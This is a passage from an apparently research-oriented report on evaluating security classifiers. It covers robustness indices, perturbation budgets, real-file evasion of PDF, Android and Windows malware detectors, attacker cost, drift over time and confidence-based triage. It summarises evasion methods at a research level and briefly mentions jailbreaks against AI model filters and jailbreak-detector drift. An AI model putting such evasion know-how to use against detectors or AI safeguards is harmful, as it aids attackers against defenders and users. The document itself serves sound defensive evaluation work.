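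The published settings allow a further check that is not in the paper. The iterative attack took ten steps of 0.01. If it started from the original input, it could not move any feature by more than 0.10, although the budget went up to 0.3. Accuracy should therefore have stayed flat for budgets above 0.10.

The reported index is consistent with this. Suppose the phishing classifier's accuracy fell in a straight line from 0.91 to 0.72 as the budget rose to 0.10 and then stayed at 0.72. The index would be

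(0.10 × 0.815 + 0.20 × 0.72) / 0.30 = 0.75

which is close to the reported 0.756. If accuracy had fallen steadily to 0.72 over the whole scale, the index would have been about 0.82. Other curves could also average 0.756, so the match is suggestive rather than conclusive.

This supports part of Rajhans and Khawarey's explanation, since small steps did limit the attack. But returning to the permitted range cannot be the cause at budgets above 0.10, because the attack never reached the limit. More importantly, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 has no reason to stop at 0.10. The one-step attack shows that the phishing classifier's robust accuracy at the maximum budget is at most 0.30, so the iterative result of 0.72 is a poor measure of its robustness.

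Both of the retrained intrusion detector's indices, 0.78 and 0.92, are higher than its accuracy without an attack, 0.73. This is impossible in a sound worst-case test, because robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy at any attack budget, or on average. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 0.73, it would have to reach 1.11 at the maximum budget to average 0.92, and accuracy cannot exceed 1.

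One possible cause is that the test used only the verdict on the altered input. If so, a change that accidentally corrected a mistake would count as a success. In a worst-case test, that input would count as a failure because the classifier got the original wrong. The published figures do not show whether this explains the whole difference or whether the table contains an error.

The improvement under the one-step attack is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Rajhans and Khawarey used the same kind of attack for retraining and testing. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing this way tends to overestimate robustness. Retraining may still have helped, but measuring the benefit would take a stronger attack.

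### What a single score hides

Even with a perfect attack, an average over budgets can conceal a sudden failure. Consider two detectors, tested on attacks only. One loses detection gradually as the budget grows, while the other performs well up to a budget of 0.2 and then collapses:

| Budget | Gradual decline | Sudden collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.19 | 52% | 90% |
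| 0.21 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0% |
| Average from 0 to 0.30 | 60% | 60% |

The averages are equal, but the detectors suit different situations. The second is far better against attackers who cannot exceed 0.19 but useless against those who can reach 0.21.

The average also depends on where the scale ends. With a maximum of 0.2, the first detector would average 70% and the second 90%. With a maximum of 0.4, the first would average 50% if its decline continued, and the second 45%. A developer could therefore change the ranking by choosing a different maximum.

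Collapses like this occur in practice. In another of their applications, Biggio and colleagues let an attacker add misleading traffic to an intrusion detector's training data. They compared two settings for the detector. One performed slightly better without an attack, but its performance dropped so quickly under attack that it became the worse choice once about 1% of the training data came from the attacker. The other setting's performance hardly changed until that share passed 30%.

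*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) recommends looking at how losses grow with the budget, because a sudden collapse points to a brittle classifier. It tests budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These are too far apart to show exactly where a collapse between 0.05 and 0.1 happens, so a tester who sees a large drop should add budgets in between.

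Some scores also average over different attacks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) presents a score from 0 to 100 that combines three components and has five grades, from "Not Robust" to "Very Robust". One version of the score averages over all attack methods, and another uses the most effective method for each of the attacker's objectives. If the score were simply the detection rate, a detector that caught 90%, 80% and 10% of attacks under three methods would average 60, or "Moderately Robust", but would score 10, or "Not Robust", against the strongest method. The second version is the relevant one for security because the attacker can choose the method, as with attack families, while the average mostly reflects how many weak methods the tester included.

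*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) also defines a "Robustness Index", but this one combines two measures of classification performance with the share of altered attacks that evade detection. Its values are not comparable with those of Rajhans and Khawarey's index, which is an average over budgets. A reader needs the formula, the attack and the maximum budget before comparing any two scores.

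### Changing only the attacks

The Robustness Index uses accuracy, which combines errors on attacks with errors on benign inputs. If a tester alters both kinds of input, accuracy falls partly because the classifier raises new false alarms on the altered benign inputs. Ordinary users do not alter their emails to get them blocked, so testers should alter only the attacks. An attacker who wants to flood analysts with false alarms calls for a separate test.

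*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) follows this rule for detectors that monitor the network inside a vehicle. The attacker changes only malicious packets, so the false-alarm rate stays the same and the main result is the detection rate under attack. The researchers also measure how much the attacker had to change, by taking the largest change to any single field in each malicious packet and averaging it over all malicious packets. Every field is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a result of 0.05 means that the most heavily altered field in each packet moved by an average of 5% of its range.

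When comparing two classifiers, or one classifier before and after retraining, the tester should also set their thresholds to the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a developer can raise the detection rate under attack just by accepting more false alarms. For example, the earlier classifier with normally distributed scores detects 50% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If attackers can lower the score of every attack by one standard deviation, its detection rate falls to 16%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the 50% but raises the false-alarm rate to 9.2%, and the classifier is no better at separating attacks from benign events than it was at the old threshold.

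*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* cites two earlier attempts to train malware detectors on altered malware, in which false-alarm rates reached 67% and 85%. The paper's own network, trained with proofs against insertion and deletion, had a false-alarm rate of 0.56%. That is far lower, but still eight times the 0.07% rate after ordinary training. An operator needs the rates under both kinds of training to decide whether the extra robustness is worth having.

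Other studies fix the false-alarm rate in advance. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) measured Android malware detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used the same rate for four network intrusion detectors. With budgets of up to 0.2, the detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest attack Zaro tried.

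Zaro then removed whole attack families from the training data and tested the detectors on those families. Average detection was 76.2% for the best detector and 22.8% for the worst. A high robustness score for altered versions of known attacks therefore gives little assurance about new kinds of attack, and Zaro recommends reporting the two results separately. His robustness figures are upper bounds, because they come from searches that can miss successful attacks.

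For detectors A and B, suppose that the false-alarm rates stay the same and that a deliberate attack lowers A's detection rate from 0.90 to 0.20 and B's from 0.60 to 0.50. At the earlier prices, the daily costs are:

| One day | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, no evasion | 10 | 40 |
| Total cost, no evasion | about $20,000 | about $40,500 |
| Missed attacks, all attackers evade | 80 | 50 |
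| Total cost, all attackers evade | about $90,000 | about $50,500 |

Detector A costs half as much as detector B when nobody tries to evade detection, but almost twice as much when everyone does. Having no detector would cost $100,000 a day, so A saves only about $10,000 a day under attack.

Most networks will face some attackers who use the evasion method and some who don't. If a share s of attacks use it, A costs about $20,000 + $70,000 × s a day and B costs about $40,500 + $10,000 × s. The costs are equal when s is about 0.34, so B is cheaper if more than about a third of attacks use the method.

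## Which changes an attacker can make and what they cost

The share of attackers who evade a detector depends partly on how hard evasion is. A perturbation budget measures this difficulty by how much the feature values change. The convention comes from image classification, where a picture still looks the same to a person if every pixel changes only slightly. In most security data, a small change to every feature value doesn't reliably leave the sample effectively the same.

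### Why the smallest change is the wrong yardstick

Changing one byte of a program can make it crash, while adding a megabyte of unused data doesn't affect how it runs. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so heavily altered malware is about as useful to an attacker as slightly altered malware.

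Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that the smallest change that fools a classifier is not necessarily the right measure of its robustness. Altered malware has to keep working, whereas a photograph remains valid whatever colours its pixels have. Many security features also have no natural distance between their values. For example, if a program calls the Windows function WriteFile, it is unclear whether replacing that call with ReadFile, which also deals with files, is a smaller change than replacing it with RegSetValueEx, which also writes data.

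Features also differ in how hard they are to change. Rosenberg and colleagues found it much easier to append text to the end of a program than to add calls to system functions. They would prefer a measure that combines a feature's effect on the verdict with the difficulty of changing it. A simple way to express the difficulty is to give each feature a price:

cost of a change = c₁ × |change in feature 1| + c₂ × |change in feature 2| + …

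If adding a text string takes 0.01 units of effort and adding a system call takes 20, then adding 500 strings takes 5 units, less than adding one call. Counting changed features would instead score the strings at 500 and the call at 1.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that no numerical measure exists for how hard a feature is to change, so researchers have to rely on experts' subjective opinions. They also call the choice of robustness measure an open question. In the example, if an expert rated a string at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the strings would count as the harder change. As with the values the defender assigns to misses and false alarms, it makes sense to try a range of plausible ratings and see whether the ranking of classifiers changes.

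### Changing the features and changing the file

Prices per feature have another problem, which is that attackers cannot edit features directly. They edit a file, and the classifier then extracts features from the result. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish feature-space attacks, which only find a list of feature values that would evade the classifier, from problem-space attacks, which produce a real object. If x is the original list of features and δ is the change the attacker wants, the real object has the features

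x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects. For example, a piece of code that adds one desired feature may need other components to run, and these add features of their own. Side effects can push the score in either direction, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone testing a real-object attack to specify which edits the attacker can make, what the object must still do afterwards, whether it would look genuine to a person inspecting it, and which automatic clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, it must survive.

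A test that limits how many features an attacker can change may overstate or understate the risk. The classifiers in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* use 3,514 features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the document's tree of objects. If a test allows up to 50 feature changes, an attacker might switch off the few features that represent the malicious script. The test would count this as an evasion, although the real file would now be harmless, and so overstate the risk. Inserting pages from a benign document is a single edit that leaves the script working, but it can switch on as many as 1,195 features. The test would exclude this edit because it exceeds the limit, and so understate the risk.

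The paper measured the gap between feature lists and files. The researchers ran a gradient-based attack with no limit on its changes against a network with ordinary training, then rebuilt 495 of the altered feature lists as PDFs:

| What counts as an evasion | Successful evasions out of 495 |
|---|---|
| The altered feature list gets a benign verdict | 495 |
| The rebuilt PDF gets a benign verdict | 354 |
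| The rebuilt PDF gets a benign verdict and is still malicious | 6 |

The network's robustness score is 0% on feature lists and 98.8% on working malware. The higher score is not reassuring, because the attack wasn't designed to keep files working. Another attack edited the same 495 files directly and used a sandbox to check that they were still malicious. All of them evaded the network, with at most two edits each.

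Pierazzi and colleagues found that counting the features an attacker must change had overstated the strength of a defence for Android. They tested the malware detector DREBIN and a hardened version of it from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attack added code from benign apps to malicious ones and assumed full knowledge of the detector. It had to change more features to evade the hardened version, but it succeeded against both versions with every app, excluding those on which the editing software failed. General statistics about the altered apps also differed little between the two versions, so the extra feature changes had made the attack almost no harder.

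Feature-level tests are still useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real-object attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same constraints. A proof that no permitted feature list evades the classifier therefore also covers every real file whose feature list is permitted. The PDF paper also cites some evidence from Tong and colleagues that training against unrealistic feature-level attacks can protect against realistic ones.

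### Permitted edits to a PDF

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* replaces the numerical budget with a list of permitted edits. It defines the distance between two PDFs as the number of main branches in which their trees differ. The data has 42 such branches, including one for pages and one for metadata. Any insertion into the pages branch counts as a distance of one, whether it adds one page or a thousand.

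A robustness property requires the classifier to still label a malicious PDF as malicious after any edit of a certain kind. The paper defines five such properties. Two cover deletions, within any one branch or any two, and three cover insertions, within any one branch, within all but one, or anywhere.

The rules cover many edits that would break the malware, so they are stricter than necessary. The guarantee still holds for the edits that leave the malware working.

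Nobody could test the permitted edits one by one, since the pages branch alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features. Instead, the proof software calculates a guaranteed range for the network's output, letting each feature that the attacker could switch on be anywhere from 0 to 1. The method, symbolic interval analysis, keeps track of which inputs each intermediate result depends on, which makes the calculated range narrower. Training then reduces the sum of two terms:

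loss on the original file + highest possible loss over the permitted edits

The software uses the guaranteed upper limit from the range calculation for the second term. The paper defines verified robust accuracy as the share of the 3,416 malicious test files that are proved robust.

The table compares three neural networks with a monotonic classifier, whose score can only rise when features are added, so that insertions never help an attacker:

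| | Ordinary training | Trained on one-branch edits | Trained on one-branch edits and insertion anywhere | Monotonic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 99.95% | 99.74% | 99.15% | 99.04% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.07% | 0.56% | 1.89% | 1.78% |
| Verified: delete within one branch | 90.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Verified: insert within one branch | 0% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
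| Verified: delete within two branches | 49.8% | 85.3% | 58.6% | 0% |
| Verified: insert anywhere | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |

The paper's main result is an average verified robust accuracy of 92.27% for the network trained on one-branch edits, but that average covers only three of the five properties. Verified robust accuracy is zero for the other two, so the average over all five is about 55%. Both averages are hard to interpret without the list of edits they cover.

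This protection causes many more false alarms, but accuracy barely reflects them, falling by only 0.21 percentage points. In a test with 2,698 benign files, false alarms rose from two to 15, while misses stayed at one. At those rates, a service that scans a million benign PDFs a day would have about 5,600 false alarms instead of 740. Protection against insertion anywhere would raise the number to about 19,000.

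### Attackers who ignore the limits

Attackers can combine edits in ways that none of the five properties covers. The researchers still expected the training to slow attackers down, because elaborate evasions are built from simple insertions and deletions, which no longer work by themselves. They tested this with the attack that edits files directly. It makes random edits, keeps the versions that the classifier scores as most benign, and repeats. The attacker sees the classifier's scores but not its internals.

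The attack eventually got all 495 files past the network trained with proofs on one-branch edits, but it needed far more edits than against the other two networks. Two edits were enough for every file against a network with ordinary training, and six against a network trained on altered files. Against the network trained with proofs, 15 edits were enough for 63% of the files, and the most resistant file took 43.

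The attack made little progress against the monotonic classifier because the attack tended to delete the malicious content. The researchers then wrote a version for an attacker who knows about the defence and moves that content to another part of the document. A single move let about 70% of the files evade the classifier. The classifier's verified score of 99% for insertion was correct, but it did not measure how easily a different kind of edit could succeed.

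The network also trained against insertion anywhere did best. It still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack adapted to it. The researchers say their search had got stuck and needed improvement, so 44% is an upper limit on the network's robustness.

Attackers can also start from a benign document and insert malicious content into it. The properties don't cover this attack because they apply only to edits of files that are already malicious. Of 250 files made this way, the network trained on one-branch edits detected none. The network trained on both one-branch edits and insertion anywhere detected 50.8%, and the monotonic classifier detected 48.8%.

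### Features that attackers can only increase

Gimenez and colleagues extended the idea of permitted edits to Windows programs, with no limit on how many edits the attacker makes. They write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′. A detector is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′ and it flags P, it also flags P′.

An attacker's edits cannot lower a classifier's score if they never lower any feature and the classifier is monotonic, meaning its score never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one that uses suitably transformed features.

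They selected 40 features that are hard to lower without a program's source code, such as its number of sections, and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack:

| Features | Classifier | AUROC without attack | Programs that no attack got past the detector |
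|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Random forest | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic network | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| 40 selected features | Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| 40 selected features | Monotonic network | 0.690 | 100% |

The monotonic network does poorly with EMBER because attackers can lower some of EMBER's features. For example, EMBER records the proportion of each character in a program's text, which attackers can reduce by adding other text. With the 40 selected features, the monotonic network has a guarantee, but its AUROC of 0.690 is so low that few operators would want it. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest with the same features the best compromise.

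Choosing the features by hand requires an expert, so the researchers also tried to learn which features attackers can lower from 1,033 examples of altered malware. A random forest trained without those features had an AUROC of 0.952, and no attack evaded it. But zero evasions in 200 programs is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%, even for these eight attacks and this time limit. The study reports AUROC instead of detection at a low false-alarm rate, so it is unknown how many false alarms dropping the features would add.

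### The attacker's cost as a measure

Robust accuracy counts an evasion that takes one edit and one that takes 43 as equal failures if the test permits both. To distinguish them, a tester can estimate the effort an attacker needs by running the best available attack and recording what each success took in edits, queries to the classifier, time or money. The result is an upper limit on the effort needed, since a better attack might require less. If the attack fails, the tester learns only that this attacker would need more effort.

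Whether evasion appears to have become easier or harder can depend on the unit used to measure it. When the PDF researchers adapted their attack to the network trained on one-branch edits, the median number of edits fell from 11 to eight, but the median number of changed features rose from 228 to 289. The number of edits is closer to the attacker's real effort, because one insertion can change hundreds of features with no extra work.

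The number of queries matters most when a service can limit them or notice suspicious ones. The PDF attack tried up to 960 versions of each file, in up to 20 rounds of 48. If the service blocked an account after ten alarms, an attack of this kind would need many accounts, even if the final file contained few edits.

An attack's cost can be compared with its reward if both are measured in money. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) does this for applications such as fraud detection. It considers attackers who can have a financial budget and who gain more from some successful attacks than from others.

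The same reasoning helps choose between detectors A and B. In the earlier example, a deliberate attack lowered A's detection rate from 0.90 to 0.20 and B's from 0.60 to 0.50. Suppose this evasion costs $300 per attack and a detected attack earns nothing. Evading A raises the attacker's chance of success by 0.70, so it pays if a successful attack is worth more than $300 / 0.70, or about $430. Because evading B raises the chance by only 0.10, a successful attack would have to be worth more than $3,000.

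If no attack on this network is worth $3,000 to the attacker, nobody will evade B, and B's errors cost the owner about $40,500 a day. A costs the owner less than that as long as fewer than about 29% of attacks are worth more than $430 to the attacker, which is the cost of evading A. A defence that doubled this cost to about $860 could make A the better choice, even if a determined attacker could still evade it every time.

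The cost per attack also depends on how often the attacker can reuse the work. A method that costs $30,000 to develop adds $300 to each of 100 attacks, but only $3 to each of 10,000. At $3, almost every attacker would evade both detectors, and B would be cheaper for the owner. Reuse may take very little time. Once Pierazzi and colleagues had built the software for their Android experiment, altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. They conclude that selling evasion as a service is realistic.

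The same edit is harder for some attackers than for others. Gimenez and colleagues note that some changes require the malware's source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that whether evasion succeeds in practice depends largely on how freely the attacker can alter the real file, and that effective defences often require knowing which alterations are possible. An estimate of how hard an edit is should therefore state what the attacker knew and had access to.

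An evaluation should state how long the attacker tried. Gimenez and colleagues gave each attack a minute per program, whereas the PDF attacks took between three days and two weeks to get all the files past a network. A detector that withstands the shorter test might fail the longer one. The evaluation should also report the spread of results as well as the average, because an attacker who needs only one working file can choose the one that is easiest to disguise.

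For the filters that protect AI models, the number of attempts is a natural measure of an attacker's effort. But Cunningham and colleagues' count of one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts does not show how much effort the next attacker would need. Skilled people learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent, and one success may be enough if the person who finds it shares it.

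## Stability over time and the reliability of confidence scores

Attackers change what they send, and legitimate activity changes too, for example when app developers start using new operating system functions. A classifier's performance can therefore decline after testing, even if nobody modifies it.

### Drift and the random split

Drift is change over time in the inputs a classifier receives. It can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes the abrupt kind as the easiest to detect. In malware, much of the change is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites research finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, then edit the code until no antivirus program flags it. Defenders also cause drift. AI developers train their models to resist known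 jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks that still succeed are different ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a jailbreak detector trained only on early examples got worse over time.

K-fold cross-validation, a common way of testing classifiers, hides drift. A researcher shuffles all the examples, splits them into k parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the others. If the examples span three years, the training set includes many that are newer than the test examples. When a test file belongs to a malware family that first appeared in the third year, the training set probably contains other files from that family. In actual use, the classifier would have to classify the first files from that family without having been trained on any others.

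Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested DREBIN and another detector, MaMaDroid:

| How they split the apps | DREBIN's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors are old, so these figures don't reflect current malware detection. They still show how much a random split can inflate a detector's measured performance.

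Pendlebury and colleagues require every training example to be older than every test example. Benign and malicious test examples must also come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can score well by telling the periods apart. Finally, the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, since F1 depends on that share.

These rules need trustworthy dates. *Beyond the TESSERACT* points out that attackers can easily change the date stored inside an app, and that malware still circulates years after it first appears. For a test that represents an app store, it recommends using the date the store published the app.

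### Area under time

Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well a detector holds up, called area under time (AUT). The tester divides the test period into N equal slots, usually months, and calculates a performance measure f for each one:

AUT(f, N) = 1 / (N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2

This is the average height of the performance curve, with straight lines joining the monthly scores. The first and last months count half as much as the others. The measure f is often F1, but it can be any score between 0 and 1.

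Suppose that detector A's detection rate falls over four months while detector B's does not:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Detector B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A's AUT is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70. This is higher than B's, but in month 4 A catches fewer attacks than B. At the earlier prices, and with false alarms unchanged, A costs about $40,000 a day on average over the four months and B about $40,500. In month 4, A costs about $60,000 a day. If retraining restores A to 0.90, an owner who can retrain every two months should choose A. An owner who can't retrain at all should probably choose B.

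AUT also changed the ranking of classifiers in the original experiment. DREBIN and a neural network that used the same features performed about equally in cross-validation. Over 24 months, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study with 259,230 apps over five years, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) again found that performance could fall by up to 50% once they removed the bias from the test. They found less drift in Windows and PDF malware.

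AUT also depends heavily on the dataset. *Beyond the TESSERACT* compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both follow the rules on time and on the share of malware. All five detectors tested had higher F1 scores on APIGraph, even over the same years. One possible reason is that APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flag it, while Transcendent requires four, so APIGraph's malware is more obvious. According to the paper, a single split between training and test periods can also favor a detector by chance, so the test is worth repeating with several split dates.

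### Confidence when the true labels arrive late

Researchers calculate AUT afterwards, using true labels that operators usually don't have in time. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that the most common drift alarms monitor a classifier's error rate, so they are of limited use for malware. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. Analysts can label only a few cases sooner. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, cite Kaspersky's count of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025.

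Operators can see the classifier's confidence in each verdict. For a classifier with a score and a threshold, confidence is lowest for inputs that score close to the threshold, and it rises with distance on either side. Operators can use it to send doubtful cases to an analyst. It can also guide active learning, where analysts label the least confident cases and the developer retrains the classifier on them. In self-training, the developer retrains the classifier on its own verdicts, without an analyst. *JailbreaksOverTime* used self-training to avoid the cost of weekly human labelling, and it reports that jailbreaks drifted slowly enough that this did not corrupt the detector.

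These methods fail when a classifier is confidently wrong. *LFreeDA* (2025), a self-training method for Windows malware, therefore accepts a verdict as a training label only if the classifier is confident and the file also resembles others in its predicted class. For an operator, the worst case is an attack confidently classified as benign, because it gets through and no analyst sees it.

### Risk, coverage and the ranking of errors

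Selective classification lets a classifier withhold its verdict when its confidence is below a chosen level. The operator might quarantine these inputs until an analyst has looked at them. Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier keeps its verdict.
- Selective risk is the share of the kept verdicts that are wrong.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If low confidence is a good sign of error, setting aside the least confident verdicts removes mostly wrong ones, so the risk falls.

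Suppose that a classifier makes ten predictions and two are wrong. In order of confidence, with the most confident first, the errors are in third and ninth place. A perfect ranking would put them in ninth and tenth place:

| Predictions kept | Selective risk, actual ranking | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0% |
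| 6 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 9 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Average | 16.4% | 3.1% |

The average in the last row is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk for someone who picks the coverage at random. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the classifier still makes its two errors. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv therefore subtract that minimum in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018):

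E-AURC = AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking of the same predictions

The "E" in E-AURC stands for excess, which here is 16.4% − 3.1% = 13.3%, or 0.133. A random ranking would have an average selective risk of 20% at every coverage, and so an E-AURC of about 0.169. The classifier's confidence is only a little better than that, mainly because the error in third place stays among the kept predictions until only two are left. If that error moved to seventh place, E-AURC would fall to 0.038.

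E-AURC also depends on the number of errors. A classifier with one error in ten predictions and a random ranking would have an E-AURC of about 0.09 on average, which is better than the 0.133 in the example. A low value can come from a good ranking or from few errors. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading E-AURC together with F1.

### Good ranking and calibrated probabilities

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is different from good ranking, and a classifier can have either without the other.

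If the classifier in the example gave all ten predictions a confidence of 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since eight are correct, but its confidence scores wouldn't help an analyst decide which predictions to check. If it gave them confidences from 99.9% down to 99.0%, with the two errors at the bottom, it would be badly calibrated, yet an analyst who checked the two predictions with the lowest confidence would find both errors.

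Developers often recalibrate a trained classifier with a formula that converts each confidence score into a more realistic one. If the formula preserves the order of the scores, the risk-coverage curve does not change. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect ranking to five sources, including noise in the data, limits of the model, errors in the ranking and shifts in the inputs. Order-preserving recalibration fixes none of them, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also explains.

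An operator who sets a threshold based on how harmful each type of error is needs confidence scores that are reliable probabilities, but if the operator simply has capacity to review 400 cases a month, the scores only need to rank the cases correctly.

### The AURORA study

Herzog and colleagues used their AURORA framework to test how well Android malware classifiers rank their own errors as apps change. Their main dataset was Hypercube, which comes from *Beyond the TESSERACT* and follows its recommendations. The version they used has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024.

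Herzog and colleagues trained the classifiers on the 67,953 apps from 2021. From January 2022, they had each classifier label one month's apps at a time, then updated it with the true labels of the apps it had classified with the least confidence. They tested budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 true labels a month, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They used the first six months to set thresholds and the other 30 to evaluate the classifiers.

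They tested ten classifiers, with two confidence scores each for HCC and CADE. They also tested four configurations of Transcendent, a conformal method that shares its name with the older dataset and measures how typical an app is of labelled examples in its predicted class. Two configurations used DREBIN as the underlying classifier, and the other two used DeepDrebin, a neural network. This gives 16 confidence scores to compare.

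#### The best detector and the best ranking

The leaders at each budget were:

| Labels a month | Highest F1 | Lowest E-AURC (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | DRMD, 33.1% | Conformal DeepDrebin, 4.95 |
| 100 | DRMD, 36.0% | DeepDrebin and conformal DeepDrebin, 4.85 |
| 200 | DRMD, 40.2% | DeepDrebin, 4.69 |
| 400 | DRMD, 43.5% | DeepDrebin, 4.53 |

DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, always had the highest F1 but never the best (lowest) E-AURC. With 400 labels, its E-AURC was 5.41, while a random ranking would score nearly 8 at the study's typical error rate of 8.1%.

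Of the 1% of verdicts that DRMD was most confident about, 13.0% were wrong, a higher share than among all its verdicts. At the low-confidence end, its ranking was as good as any other classifier's. Its 400 least confident verdicts each month contained 30.6% of its errors, compared with 30.3% for DeepDrebin and 11.7% for a random choice. No classifier's 400 least confident verdicts contained more than a third of its errors. DeepDrebin's ranking is better for an operator who worries about confident errors, but it offers little advantage to one who only wants to fill a monthly review list.

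#### Setting uncertain cases aside

Herzog and colleagues then simulated selective classification. At the start of each month they set a threshold that would have set aside an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months, and measured F1 on the verdicts that remained. These are eight of the 16 results at 400 labels:

| Classifier | Confidence score | F1 on all apps | F1 on the rest | E-AURC (× 100) |
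|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | Distance from threshold | 43.5% | 43.6% | 5.41 |
| RAMDA | Probability of its verdict | 41.5% | 34.2% | 6.15 |
| HCC | Probability of its verdict | 39.1% | 25.8% | 5.36 |
| HCC | Comparison with labelled neighbours | 39.1% | 43.2% | 7.12 |
| DeepDrebin | Probability of its verdict | 38.5% | 31.1% | 4.53 |
| DeepDrebin | Conformal, five-part version | 38.4% | 45.4% | 4.70 |
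| CADE | Distance from known groups | 38.3% | 42.5% | 8.20 |
| SecSVM | Distance from threshold | 26.8% | 22.5% | 5.61 |

F1 fell for nine of the 16 scores at this budget and for ten at each of the lower budgets. DeepDrebin, which ranked errors best, lost 7.4 points.

Setting aside a classifier's least certain verdicts can lower both its error rate and its F1, because F1 doesn't count benign apps that are classified correctly. Suppose a month has 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware. A classifier detects 40, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50. It then sets aside its 30 least certain alarms, of which 20 are correct and ten false. A third of these verdicts are wrong, compared with 8% overall, so the confidence score has identified less reliable verdicts, and the error rate on the rest falls to 7.2%. But the rest include only 20 detections and still all 60 misses, so F1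 falls to 0.36.

An analyst would still see the 20 detections. If the analyst judged all 30 apps correctly, the combined F1 would rise to 0.53. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that F1 on the remaining verdicts does not measure the outcome after review. Their result is a serious warning for an operator who discards uncertain cases or never reviews them, but it doesn't show that sending such cases to analysts makes detection worse.

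The choice of confidence score strongly affected the results. HCC made the same predictions with both scores, but F1 fell by 13.3 points with one and rose by 4.1 with the other. Part of this difference arises because the two scores set aside different shares of the apps, 10.2% and 16.2%. The largest loss in the study, 35.5 points for CADE with its other score, is hard to interpret because many apps had tied scores and the threshold set aside about twice as many as intended.

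#### Decline over 30 months

To measure decline, Herzog and colleagues used the Theil–Sen slope. For every pair of months, they divided the change in F1 by the number of months between them, and took the median over all pairs:

slope = median of (F1 in month j − F1 in month i) / (j − i), over all pairs with i < j

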